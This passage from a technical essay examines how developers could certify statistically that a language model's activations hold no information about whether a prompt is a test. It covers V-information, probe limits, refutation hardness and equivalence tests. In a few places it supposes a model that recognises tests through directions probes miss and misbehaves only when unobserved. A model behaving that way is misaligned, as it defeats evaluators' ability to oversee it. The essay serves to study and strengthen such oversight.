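For $b = 1$ and $d$ = 4,096, the exponent is −1/4,098, so an error of 0.1 takes about $10^{4{,}098}$ samples, ignoring constants. An error of 0.1 is still too large to certify a ceiling of 0.01 bits. If the estimate is 0.5 everywhere but the true probability could be 0.6, the mutual information could be as high as 0.029 bits.

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They assume that the probability density changes at a limited rate, divide the space into cells, and count the samples in each. Their error bound becomes small only when there are many more samples than cells. If each point in the space consists of 4,096 numbers, even splitting each number's range in two gives about $10^{1{,}233}$ cells.

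Under a much stronger smoothness assumption, $b$ = 4,096, the exponent is −1/3 and the formula gives a sample size of only 1,000. But the developer would have to assume limits on thousands of successive derivatives, and the constants that the formula leaves out could be enormous.

The samples cannot confirm any value of $b$ the developer picks. Pichler and colleagues write that such assumptions are "not subject to empirical test". Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by plotting the same data points twice, once as noisy points around a smooth curve and once with a jagged curve that passes close to every point, leaving almost no noise. According to Barber's survey of earlier work, however, if a developer assumes some minimum smoothness and the true function is smoother, the extra smoothness can narrow intervals that hold for most activations, but only up to twice the assumed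 exponent. Benefiting from smoothness beyond that requires excluding some functions by assumption.

Distances between real activations show how strong the assumption would have to be. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final-layer activations were 0.620 apart. A function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that distance has a slope of about 1.6. For any assignment of yes and no to those prompts, some function that is never steeper than this reproduces every label. Assuming that $\pi(x)$ is never steeper than this would therefore rule out none of the possible labelings. The developer would have to assume, and justify, a much gentler maximum slope.

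### Assuming fewer dimensions

A more promising idea is that activations may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Under suitable conditions, the surface's number of dimensions, called the intrinsic dimension, replaces $d$ in the formula. For $b = 1$ and an error of 0.1, the formula gives $10^{d+2}$ samples, so three dimensions would take 100,000 samples and ten would take a trillion. Abdelaleem and colleagues describe the same exponential growth for traditional estimates of mutual information, where the number of samples depends on the dimensions of both variables.

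The developer has to assume both low dimension and smoothness, because low dimension alone gives no upper bound. The points in the lookup table come from the same distribution as the real activations, so they lie on the same surface, and the argument holds even if that surface is a line.

Samples cannot establish the dimension either. Methods for estimating it generally compare distances between neighbouring points, so they miss any direction in which the activations vary much less than the typical gap between neighbours. The common shortcut of keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most can discard information about a particular label, because how much a direction varies does not indicate how much information it has about that label. If the model encodes "this is a test" as a shift of 0.01 in a direction in which the activations otherwise don't vary, that direction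 determines the label but would be among the first discarded.

### Nothing beyond what the text reveals

The prompt usually reveals a lot about the concept, so a developer might claim only that the activations contain no information about it beyond what the text reveals. This means that the activation $X$ and the label $Y$ are conditionally independent given what the text reveals, $Z$, or $I(X;Y \mid Z) = 0$.

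If $Z$ is the whole prompt, the claim is true even of a model that recognises every test, because the activation adds no information once the prompt is known. The claim is informative only if $Z$ is a summary of the text, such as its length, its topic or an embedding (a vector that another model computes from the text). The developer could then test whether the activations reveal anything about the label that the summary does not.

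Shah and Peters (2019) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, for a continuous summary such as an embedding, no useful test for extra information exists without further assumptions. If a test wrongly reports extra information at most 5% of the time for every distribution that has none, it also reports extra information at most 5% of the time when there is some, however much there is and however large the sample.

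Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this with another lookup table. Each of its $M$ rows now holds a unique summary, an activation and a label. The summary identifies the row and therefore the label, so the activation adds no further information about the label. Unless a row repeats, samples from the table look exactly like samples from the original distribution, in which the activation may add a great deal.

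Shuffling the labels gives a valid test of plain independence, but Shah and Peters show that nothing similar works once the developer has to account for a continuous summary, which limits claims that extra information is present. A valid test at the 5% level would find no extra information at least 95% of the time even if some were present, so finding none is not evidence of absence. Samples don't give a useful upper bound on the extra information either, because when the summary is unrelated to everything else, the extra information equals the ordinary mutual information, for which samples give no such bound.

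For claims of presence, a summary that takes only a few values avoids the problem. If the summary is the prompt's length in tokens, the developer can make the comparison valid by shuffling labels only among prompts of equal length. If the summary is continuous, the developer can sort the prompts into narrow bins and shuffle within each, assuming that the distribution of activations changes only gradually with the summary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that binning raises the false positive rate by at most $Lh\sqrt{2n}$, where $h$ is the width of a bin and $L$ measures how quickly the distribution changes.

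Suppose the summary runs from 0 to 1, $L$ is 1 and there are 10,000 prompts. To keep the increase below five percentage points, the bins can be no wider than 0.00035, which makes about 2,800 bins with three or four prompts each. That is workable. With two such summaries there would be about eight million bins, so nearly every prompt would be alone in its bin and shuffling would change almost nothing. The problem is worse for an embedding, which has hundreds of dimensions.

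*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) derives the smallest dependence that the best such test can reliably detect. Dependence is measured as the distance between the true distribution and the nearest one in which the probe's output adds no information about the label beyond the summary. For a one-dimensional summary and two variables with a few values each, such as a probe's yes-or-no output and the label, this limit shrinks as $n^{-2/5}$ with $n$ prompts. With 10,000 prompts it is about 0.025, ignoring constants. Replacing the activation with a probe's output also limits the claim to what that probe can read.

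## Bounding what a stated family of probes can read

No number of samples can rule out every way of predicting a label from activations, because one of those ways is a lookup table. A developer can instead name a family V of probes, such as all linear probes whose weights stay below some limit, and claim that on this distribution of inputs, no probe in V predicts the label better than guessing by more than a stated amount. This claim is weaker than saying that the activations carry no information about the label, but for some families a developer can prove it from a sample.

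### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the amount. Each probe $q$ in V turns an activation into probabilities for the label. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that any probe in the family can reach,

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y \mid X)\right],$$

and $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest penalty among probes that ignore the activation and always give the same probabilities. V-information is the difference:

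$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

The family V must allow probes to ignore the activation, so V-information is never negative. If V also contains every fixed guess, $H_V(Y)$ is the ordinary entropy $H(Y)$, and V-information cannot exceed mutual information. V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible predictor, because one of them gives the true probabilities, and its average penalty is $H(Y \mid X)$.

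An upper bound on V-information covers every probe in the family, including those nobody has trained, so it is a much stronger statement than a report that one trained probe failed.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two kinds of information with encrypted messages. A message encrypted with the RSA cipher has the same mutual information with any label as its plain text. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, the V-information is close to zero before decryption and well above zero after it. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) proves a similar result without a cipher. It gives two ways to store the same bits in the same amount of space. In one, a reader who may look at only a limited number of memory cells can do no better than guess any given bit. In the other, the reader can look up each bit in a single cell.

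Decryption raises V-information, so V-information does not obey the data processing inequality. A language model's layers can raise it too. Even if no linear probe can read "this prompt is a test" at layer 10, the model may compute it by layer 11, so a developer who wants to cover both layers must measure both.

The choice of probe family matters as much as the choice of layer. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover the attribute with other families. On three datasets, the representations generally hid the attribute from the family used in training but leaked it to the others.

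### How many examples an upper bound needs

Let $\hat I_V$ be the V-information of the sample itself, computed with whichever probe in V fits these $n$ examples best. Xu and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits its distance from the true value. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\left|I_V - \hat I_V\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can follow pure noise. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal chance, to each example. Then look for the probe whose log-probabilities line up best with the signs:

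$$\mathfrak{R}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{q \in V}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i \log q(y_i \mid x_i)\right|\right].$$

If the family can memorise any labelling, as a lookup table can, this number stays large however many examples there are, and the theorem gives no useful bound. For many restricted families, this number shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The factor of 4 arises because the proof estimates two entropies, and each estimate adds $2\mathfrak{R}_n$ to the bound.

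The other term accounts for chance variation in the sample. $B$ bounds the size of any log-probability that a probe in V can output, so replacing one example can change an average penalty by at most $2B/n$. The theorem does not apply to a family whose probes can give the true label zero probability, because such a family has no finite $B$.

Xu and colleagues work out one case in full, as Corollary 1.1. The probe is linear and predicts the label as a number, with Gaussian error of variance 1. Activations have length at most $k_x$, labels have size at most $k_y$, and the probe's weights, taken together, have norm at most 1. With $M = (k_x + k_y)^2 + \ln 2\pi$, the error is at most

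$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{4n}}\left(1 + 4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right).$$

Set both lengths to 1, so that $M = 4 + 1.84 = 5.84$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.025 and the bracket is 11.87. The error is then about $34.6/\sqrt{n}$, and a tolerance of 0.01 nats requires

$$n = \left(\frac{34.6}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 12 \text{ million examples}.$$

(The proof has a 4 where the printed corollary has a 1 inside the bracket, which would raise the constant to about 43. It also uses a larger $B$ than necessary, which pulls the other way, so the order of magnitude holds.)

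Twelve million labelled prompts is a lot, but a developer could conceivably collect that many, unlike the $10^{4{,}098}$ samples required when assuming only smoothness. The formula does not include the number of dimensions because the limit on the weights bounds the number of samples needed instead.

The bound is also loose for the purpose of showing absence, because it guards against errors in both directions. An upper bound needs only one of them. Take a logistic probe, which computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and suppose that the family's limits keep every score between $-S$ and $S$. The best probe for the true distribution is fixed before anyone draws the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average penalty. The probe that fits the sample best has a penalty at least as low. If $\hat L$ is that lowest penalty on the training data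 and the label is balanced, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$I_V \le \ln 2 - \hat L + S\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Overfitting lowers $\hat L$ and raises the ceiling, so the complexity of the family no longer affects whether the ceiling is valid, only whether it is low enough to be useful. If the labels are pure noise, overfitting adds at most $S/(2\sqrt{n})$ to the ceiling on average, where $S$ is the largest weight length times the largest activation length (counting the constant $b$ as a weight). At 95% confidence, the ceiling on noise is about $1.72\,S/\sqrt{n}$. For $S = 1$, a ceiling of 0.01 nats requires about 30,000 examples.

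But $S = 1$ is a severe limit, because a probe with that bound can never give a probability above 73%. For $S = 10$, the developer needs about three million examples. The stricter ceiling of 0.0001 bits requires about 620 million examples even for $S = 1$.

### Equal class means

For linear probes, V-information is exactly zero when the average activation is the same for every value of the label. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this condition holds if and only if the label is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear predictor does better with the activations than without them under any convex loss. A convex loss is one whose graph never curves downward, and the usual log penalty is convex in the score. The paper uses the theorem to edit activations so that the averages match.

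One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. If we replace every activation with the average activation of its class, any linear predictor gives each example the average score of its class, so the expected loss cannot rise. If the class averages are equal, every example then has the same activation and gets the same score. The predictor therefore did no better than a constant guess on the original activations.

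For the other direction, start from the best constant guess and ask whether a small weight on the activation would help. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations for yes and no, and $p$ the share of yes labels. For the log penalty, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the averages differ, a small step in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the penalty, so the label was not guarded.

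The theorem concerns the averages of the whole distribution, and in a sample they will practically never be equal. A developer needs a version for averages that are close. The log penalty $\ln(1+e^{-u})$ lies above its tangent $\ln 2 - u/2$, and from this it follows that for a balanced label and weights of length at most $W$,

$$I_V \le \frac{W}{4}\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert \text{ nats}.$$

An upper confidence bound on the distance between two averages is therefore enough for a ceiling on everything that these probes can read.

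However, the weight limit can keep the ceiling low even when the activations determine the label. Suppose again that a model encodes "this is a test" as a shift of 0.01 in a direction in which activations otherwise don't vary. With weights of length at most 1, no linear probe gains more than 0.0025 nats, but a probe with a weight of 1,000 would give the right answer a probability of more than 99%. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe the general case: a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability barely above one half has perfect accuracy but almost no V-information. This requires a limit on the weights, since otherwise scaling them up would make the same classifier confident. A developer who reports a ceiling should also report the weight limit and the scale of the activations.

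Equal averages do not limit accuracy either, even with no weight limit. Imagine a single number in the activation with these values:

| Label | 90% of the time | 10% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| No | −1 | 9 | 0 |

The average activation is the same for both labels, so the label is linearly guarded. But the rule "yes if the activation is positive" is right 90% of the time. Giving the activation a positive weight doesn't lower the probe's log loss, because the probe is then wrong on the other 10% with scores nine times the usual size, which cancels the gain. A few extreme activations can therefore hide a separation that is obvious in a histogram. Linear guardedness means that no linear probe has a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation, but a linear probe can still classify more accurately.

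### What a later classifier can still recover

Ravfogel and colleagues call activations $\varepsilon$-guarded if the V-information is below $\varepsilon$. They ask whether a linear classifier that is trained for some other task and works from guarded activations can reveal more than $\varepsilon$ through its output.

If that classifier has only two outputs, they reveal no more about the concept than a probe of the same kind could read directly, at least for a simplified family of linear models that output one of two fixed probabilities depending on the sign of the score. Anyone who reads the concept from a yes-or-no output can only keep the answer, flip it or ignore it, and the result is again a linear rule of the same kind. The paper proves a similar bound for accuracy. On balanced data, if no linear classifier predicts the concept with more than 51% accuracy, then the share of yes outputs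 from any linear yes-or-no classifier differs by at most two percentage points between the two groups.

This protection disappears when a classifier has more than two outputs. For example, four clusters of activations could lie in the four quadrants of a plane, with the concept present in the upper right and lower left and absent in the other two. If the clusters are symmetric, the activations with the concept and those without it have the same average, so the label is linearly guarded. A classifier with one output per quadrant can still identify the quadrant by computing four linear scores and picking the highest, and the quadrant determines the label. The label has the same exclusive-or structure as in the example of the code word and the report, and recovering it this way requires no hidden layer.

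Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After an erasure method removed gender, linear models predicted it at most two percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers then trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained classifiers to leak gender, four to eight outputs were enough to recover it perfectly.

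This matters for the final layer of a language model, where a linear map gives each token a score. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the scores are linear in the activation but the choice of the highest score is not. A linear probe is therefore a poorer match for this layer than it looks, despite earlier work arguing that a linear output layer could not recover a linearly erased concept. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so linear guardedness at its last layer would not guarantee that it writes the same words in tests as in ordinary use. The experiment shows only that such a leak is possible, because its classifiers were trained to leak the concept rather than to predict text, as a real output layer is.

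There is also some direct evidence that a concept can affect a model's output while standard probes miss it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with seven to nine billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a vector to the activations steered the output towards the right task, but a two-layer probe and two methods for translating activations into words all failed to decode the answer. These exceptions were rare, but anyone making a safety case would have to argue that the dangerous concept is not one of them.

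### When nobody can find the best probe

All these ceilings depend on the best probe in the family. The bound for logistic probes, for example, uses the lowest penalty that any of them reaches on the training data. If the developer's software stops at a worse probe, the reported ceiling is too low and the guarantee no longer holds.

For linear probes with a convex loss, the developer can bound how far the trained probe falls short of the best one in the family. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so if training stops at weights where the loss has gradient $g$, and all allowed weights have length at most $W$, the lowest possible loss is at most $2W\lVert g \rVert$ below the one reached. The developer can compute this number and add it to the ceiling. The same holds for a linear probe on any fixed set of transformed features, such as all products of two numbers in the activation,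 which would be enough to read an exclusive-or.

A probe with trainable hidden layers offers no such check. Its loss has many local minima, and a run that ends at 50% accuracy may have missed a much better setting of the weights. Even a thousand failed runs leave that possibility open. The developer would like a procedure that certifies that no good probe exists without relying on a search for one.

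*Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (Kothari and Livni, 2017) proves that this is no shortcut. The paper studies refutation, in which a test receives labelled examples and must distinguish two cases. In the first, called structure, some function in a given class has a correlation of at least $\delta$ with the labels. In the second, called noise, the labels are fair coin tosses. The test must answer correctly with probability at least two thirds in each case, and repeating it on fresh examples makes mistakes as rare as desired. An answer of "noise" is the evidence required for a claim of absence, because the test would rarely give it if any function in the class correlated that strongly with the labels.

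Agnostic learning is the task of finding a predictor almost as good as the best function in the class, without assuming that any of them is perfect. Anyone who can do this can also refute, by training on half of the examples and checking the result on the other half. More surprisingly, a refutation test can also be used to learn. Kothari and Livni run the test on a mixture of real examples and examples with coin-toss labels, and shift the mixture one example at a time. The test usually returns "structure" when all the examples are real and "noise" when all the labels are coin tosses, so at some point in between, switching a single example must affect the result. They put a new activation in that position, try both labels, and use the test's results as a weak prediction. Boosting, a standard method, then combines many weak predictions into a good one.

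If the refutation test uses $m$ examples and takes time $T$, the resulting learner takes time $T m^2/\varepsilon^2$ and uses about $m^3/\varepsilon^2$ examples to come within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the best function. So a class with no efficient learner has no efficient certificate of absence. But the equivalence is coarse. A test that used 10,000 examples would give a learner that needs about $10^{14}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so certifying absence could still take far fewer examples and much less time than learning. The learner's predictor also need not belong to the class, so failing to find a good member of the class is not by itself evidence that learning is hard.

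With unlimited computing time, refutation needs only the number of examples set by the Rademacher complexity, but the computation may be infeasible. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, each independently positive or negative with equal probability, and the label indicates with 60% accuracy whether an even number of five particular entries are positive. There are about $10^{16}$ ways to choose the five entries. A few thousand examples are enough to identify the right choice, because no wrong one would match the labels as often by chance. But no known method avoids a very long search, and the search becomes hopeless if the rule uses twenty entries instead of five. A small neural network can compute such a rule, so a general method of certification for small neural networks would have to solve this problem too.

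Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, list other classes that researchers believe to be hard in the same way, such as decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. A developer who can choose inputs and ask for their labels can learn some of these classes faster if the inputs are known to have a particular distribution. Lange and Qiao prove that this advantage largely disappears for algorithms that must also detect when the data break this assumption. Such an algorithm can be at most polynomially faster than one that learns from random examples alone.

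Finding the best probe can be computationally hard even for linear probes when they are scored by accuracy, because the number of wrong answers, unlike log loss, is not convex. Kothari and Livni describe a result by Daniely and co-authors that, under standard assumptions about random logic problems, learning yes-or-no linear rules is hard when none of them fits perfectly. The rule in the table above that was right 90% of the time was easy to find because the input was a single number. With thousands of numbers, a developer can certify that no linear probe has a lower log loss than the one found, but may have no feasible way to certify that no linear rule has a higher accuracy.

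These are worst-case results. A language model learns its concepts by gradient descent, so a probe trained the same way may well be able to find them in most cases. But this is an assumption about how models encode concepts, and a failed probe gives no evidence for it.

### Random labels and code lengths

People who train probes have long worried about the opposite mistake, crediting a model with something the probe learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe to predict it. Since the assignment is arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still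 presents the check as a baseline.

A linear probe on ELMo, an older language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so nearly all of its success could in principle come from memorising. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not consistently help. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random parts of speech to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on the real ones.

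The control task is a practical analogue of Rademacher complexity, since both measure how well a family of probes fits random labels. Selectivity is a poor guide to choosing a probe for a claim of absence, because it favours weak probes, whose failure is weaker evidence that the concept is absent. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task does not resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the language model's weights are random, so it also depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is which. The control task is therefore modestly useful here, because a probe that learns the random tags but fails on the concept can at least read something from these activations.

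Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on what they have so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. For $K$ possible labels, the total length is

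$$t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i\big(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{their activations}\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks and $S$ is the number of blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for its slow start.

In ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Code length ranked them the other way, since the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight and code length in none. Code length also distinguished the trained model from one with random weights above its lowest layer, which mutual information cannot do.

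Voita and Titov note that mutual information limits how much a probe can compress the labels, so a code length, like any probe's cross-entropy, can prove that a concept is present but not that it is absent. The learning curve behind the code is still worth publishing, because if the probe was improving with each block when the examples ran out, the developer stopped too early. A flat curve gives only limited reassurance, since a probe, like a neural estimator, may find nothing until the sample is large enough.

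A probe may also read something other than the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analyse activations made of two separate parts, one holding the concept and the other holding features for a different task. Even when the concept's part predicts the label perfectly, a linear probe trained to maximise the margin between the classes will also put weight on the other part if that part separates the hardest examples. Using both parts widens the margin but does not improve accuracy.

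Kumar and colleagues then tried to remove concepts from trained classifiers by training against a probe. In one dataset of sentence pairs that may contradict each other, the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. The probe's accuracy stopped falling near the rate at which the contradiction label alone predicted the concept, which was above 50%, and the classifier still relied on the negation words. They prove that a probe can have exactly the same accuracy on a representation without the concept as on one that still depends on it.

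The same could happen with "this prompt is a test". If 80% of benchmark prompts are about mathematics and 80% of ordinary prompts are not, a probe can reach 80% accuracy even if the model represents only the topic. A score of 80% is then no evidence either way about whether the model recognises tests. The developer can match the two groups of prompts on topic, length and style, which brings the baseline back to 50%, but the ceiling then applies only to the matched prompts.

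## Testing that a probe's score is negligible

Suppose a developer trains a probe to tell tests from ordinary prompts, fixes its weights, and uses it to score 100 new prompts of each kind. The AUROC is 0.55, which is not significantly different from 0.5, so the developer reports that the probe found nothing.

With 100 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04, so only an estimate above 0.58 or below 0.42 would differ significantly from chance (0.5). If the true AUROC were 0.55, more than three in four such studies would find no significant difference. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of reform in statistics, Patra and Jha (2026) warn that "not significant" does not mean "no effect". A developer could get a non-significant result by collecting less data. With enough data, even a difference far too small to matter becomes significant in the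 ordinary test.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the probe's score is informative enough to matter. The developer then needs enough data to reject that assumption.

### Two tests against a margin

Donald Schuirmann described the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, in 1987 for showing that the body absorbs two versions of a drug equally well. Daniël Lakens wrote a practical primer on it in 2017. For a probe's AUROC, it works like this:

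1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest departure from 0.5 that still counts as negligible. Say it is 0.02.
2. Score held-out prompts of both kinds, and compute the AUROC estimate $\hat A$ and its standard error SE.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true AUROC is 0.52 or more. Reject it at the 5% level if $(\hat A - 0.52)/\text{SE} < -1.645$.
4. Test the hypothesis that the true AUROC is 0.48 or less. Reject it if $(\hat A - 0.48)/\text{SE} > 1.645$.
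5. Call the AUROC negligible only if both tests reject.

The fourth step is necessary because flipping the sign of a probe's score turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, so the two values are equally informative.

Both tests reject exactly when the whole interval $\hat A \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$ lies between 0.48 and 0.52. This is a 90% confidence interval, although the error rate is 5%. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains why. Certification requires both tests to reject, so a false certification can occur only if one of them rejects a true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

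With a standard error of 0.0068, an estimate of 0.505 gives an interval from 0.494 to 0.516 and passes. An estimate of 0.510 gives an interval from 0.499 to 0.521 and fails, although it is not significantly different from 0.5. The second result is inconclusive, so the developer needs more prompts.

### 3,600 prompts of each kind

The AUROC estimate is the share of all pairs of a test and an ordinary prompt in which the test has the higher score. If the scores have the same continuous distribution in both groups, with $n_1$ tests and $n_0$ ordinary prompts, its variance is

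$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A) = \frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0} \approx \frac{1}{6n} \quad\text{for } n \text{ of each}.$$

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.5 and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. The estimate passes if it falls within $0.02 - 1.645\,\text{SE}$ of 0.5. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.282 standard errors of its mean, the margin has to equal $1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927$ standard errors, which gives

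$$n = \frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{2.927}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}600.$$

Using 0.842, the point below which 80% of the distribution lies, is an easy mistake. It gives about 2,600 prompts of each kind, but with that many the chance of passing is only 60%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 in its tables of how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. They give 2,164 questions for the benchmark MMLU at a margin of two percentage points, but 80% power would take about 3,000.

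Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Any real signal also increases that number, even a negligible one. If the true AUROC is 0.51, the developer needs about 10,300 prompts of each kind to have an 80% chance of passing, nearly three times as many as at 0.5. The formula also applies only to independent prompts, and 3,600 rewordings of a few dozen templates provide much less evidence than 3,600 independent prompts.

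A probe can pass this test and still reveal the label. Suppose half of the test prompts score higher than every ordinary prompt and the other half score lower. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, but extreme scores identify every test prompt. (The variance of the estimated AUROC is then $1/(4n)$, so the sample has to be 1.5 times as large.) Opposite effects can also cancel across topics, for example if test prompts score higher than ordinary prompts about code and lower than ordinary prompts about health. Singh documents similar cancellation in benchmark results. In 145 comparisons a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

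To catch the extreme scores, the developer can sort the scores into four bins and test whether the bin is nearly independent of the label. *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) provides equivalence tests that bound the typical relative difference between each cell's share of the cases and the share expected under independence. With two labels, four equally full bins and 10,000 prompts, the test has a 90% chance of certifying a tolerance of 0.038 when the bins and labels are independent. If the two labels are equally common, that tolerance limits the mutual information between the bin and the label to about 0.002 bits.

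The error rates are only approximate, though. In simulations with 600 samples, the simpler version of the test wrongly certified some tables of this size 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and a resampling version did so up to 7% of the time.

### Every linear direction at once

This all applies to one fixed probe, which may be badly trained. Under stronger assumptions, a developer can test every linear probe at once. If the average activation is the same for both labels, no linear probe has a lower log loss than a constant guess, so the developer can try to show that the averages are close.

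Assume that the activations for each label follow a Gaussian distribution, that the two distributions have the same covariance, and that the developer knows it. The developer can then whiten the activations, which means transforming them linearly so that every direction has a variance of 1 within each group and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. If the group averages are now a distance $D$ apart, the best linear direction has an AUROC of

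$$A_{\text{best}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The distance between the two sample averages overstates $D$, because noise in every dimension adds to it. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ prompts of each kind, the noise adds $2d/n$ to the squared distance on average. For 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 prompts of each kind, this is 0.82. A developer who forgot about it would conclude that the best direction has an AUROC of 0.74, even if the true averages were identical. The corrected estimate is

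$$\widehat{D^2} = \lVert \bar x_1 - \bar x_0 \rVert^2 - \frac{2d}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{D^2}\big) = \frac{8d}{n^2} + \frac{8D^2}{n}.$$

Suppose this estimate is exactly zero. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $D^2$ at which an estimate of zero or less would occur only 5% of the time:

$$D^2 = 1.645\sqrt{\frac{8d}{n^2} + \frac{8D^2}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 prompts of each kind, the solution is about 0.031, so the best direction could still have an AUROC of nearly 0.55. Bringing this down to 0.52 takes about 60,000 of each. The table compares this with a fixed probe, in prompts of each kind for a margin of 0.02:

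| What the test covers | Enough if the estimate is exactly at chance | Enough for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed probe | 1,100 | 3,600 |
| All linear directions | 60,000 | 93,000 |

Covering infinitely many probes thus takes about 26 times as many prompts at 80% power. The number of prompts grows only with the square root of the number of activation dimensions, so four times as many dimensions would require about twice as many prompts.

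The assumptions matter more than the sample size. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million distinct entries, and errors in the directions with the least variance distort the whitened distance most. If the distributions are not Gaussian, a probe can be accurate even when the class averages are equal, because a few extreme activations can offset a clear separation among the rest. Testing a fixed probe requires neither an accurate covariance matrix nor Gaussian distributions.

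### Who sets the margin, and from what

A margin of 0.02 can be too loose. If the activations fully reveal the label on 2% of inputs and contain nothing about it on the others, the best possible AUROC is only 0.52. Such a model could limit its misbehavior to inputs where it was sure that nobody was testing it. A developer who can accept at most a hundred revealing inputs in a million would need a margin of about 0.0001, for which the formula gives 140 million prompts of each kind.

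A measure closer to the harm can require much less testing. The developer could fix a threshold that the probe's scores almost never reach in tests, then count how many ordinary prompts score above it. If none of 30,000 do, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one in 10,000 on their share, for this probe and threshold.

So the margin should be based on what the model could do with the information. Patra and Jha give the example of a school district that tries out a reading app and decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. The district itself loses if its margin is wrong, whereas an AI developer benefits from a wide margin and other people may bear the harm. Someone without a stake in the release should approve the margin and the sample size before anyone sees the data. The sample size matters because a developer who keeps adding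 prompts until the interval fits within the margin will certify too often. In Patra and Jha's simulation of the same abuse with ordinary significance tests, checking the data 100 times raised the false positive rate from 5% to 37.6%.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares models that differ in how they route text between specialised subnetworks. At a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, five of ten pairs were equivalent, and at 0.03 all ten were.

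Few recent studies of language models derive the margin from harm, and many have no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found none that declared a margin in advance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of five percentage points because the gap to the next group of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the tests with margins of three and seven. That is a sensible way to choose between models, but a safety reviewer could not use it to judge whether a five-point difference is harmless.

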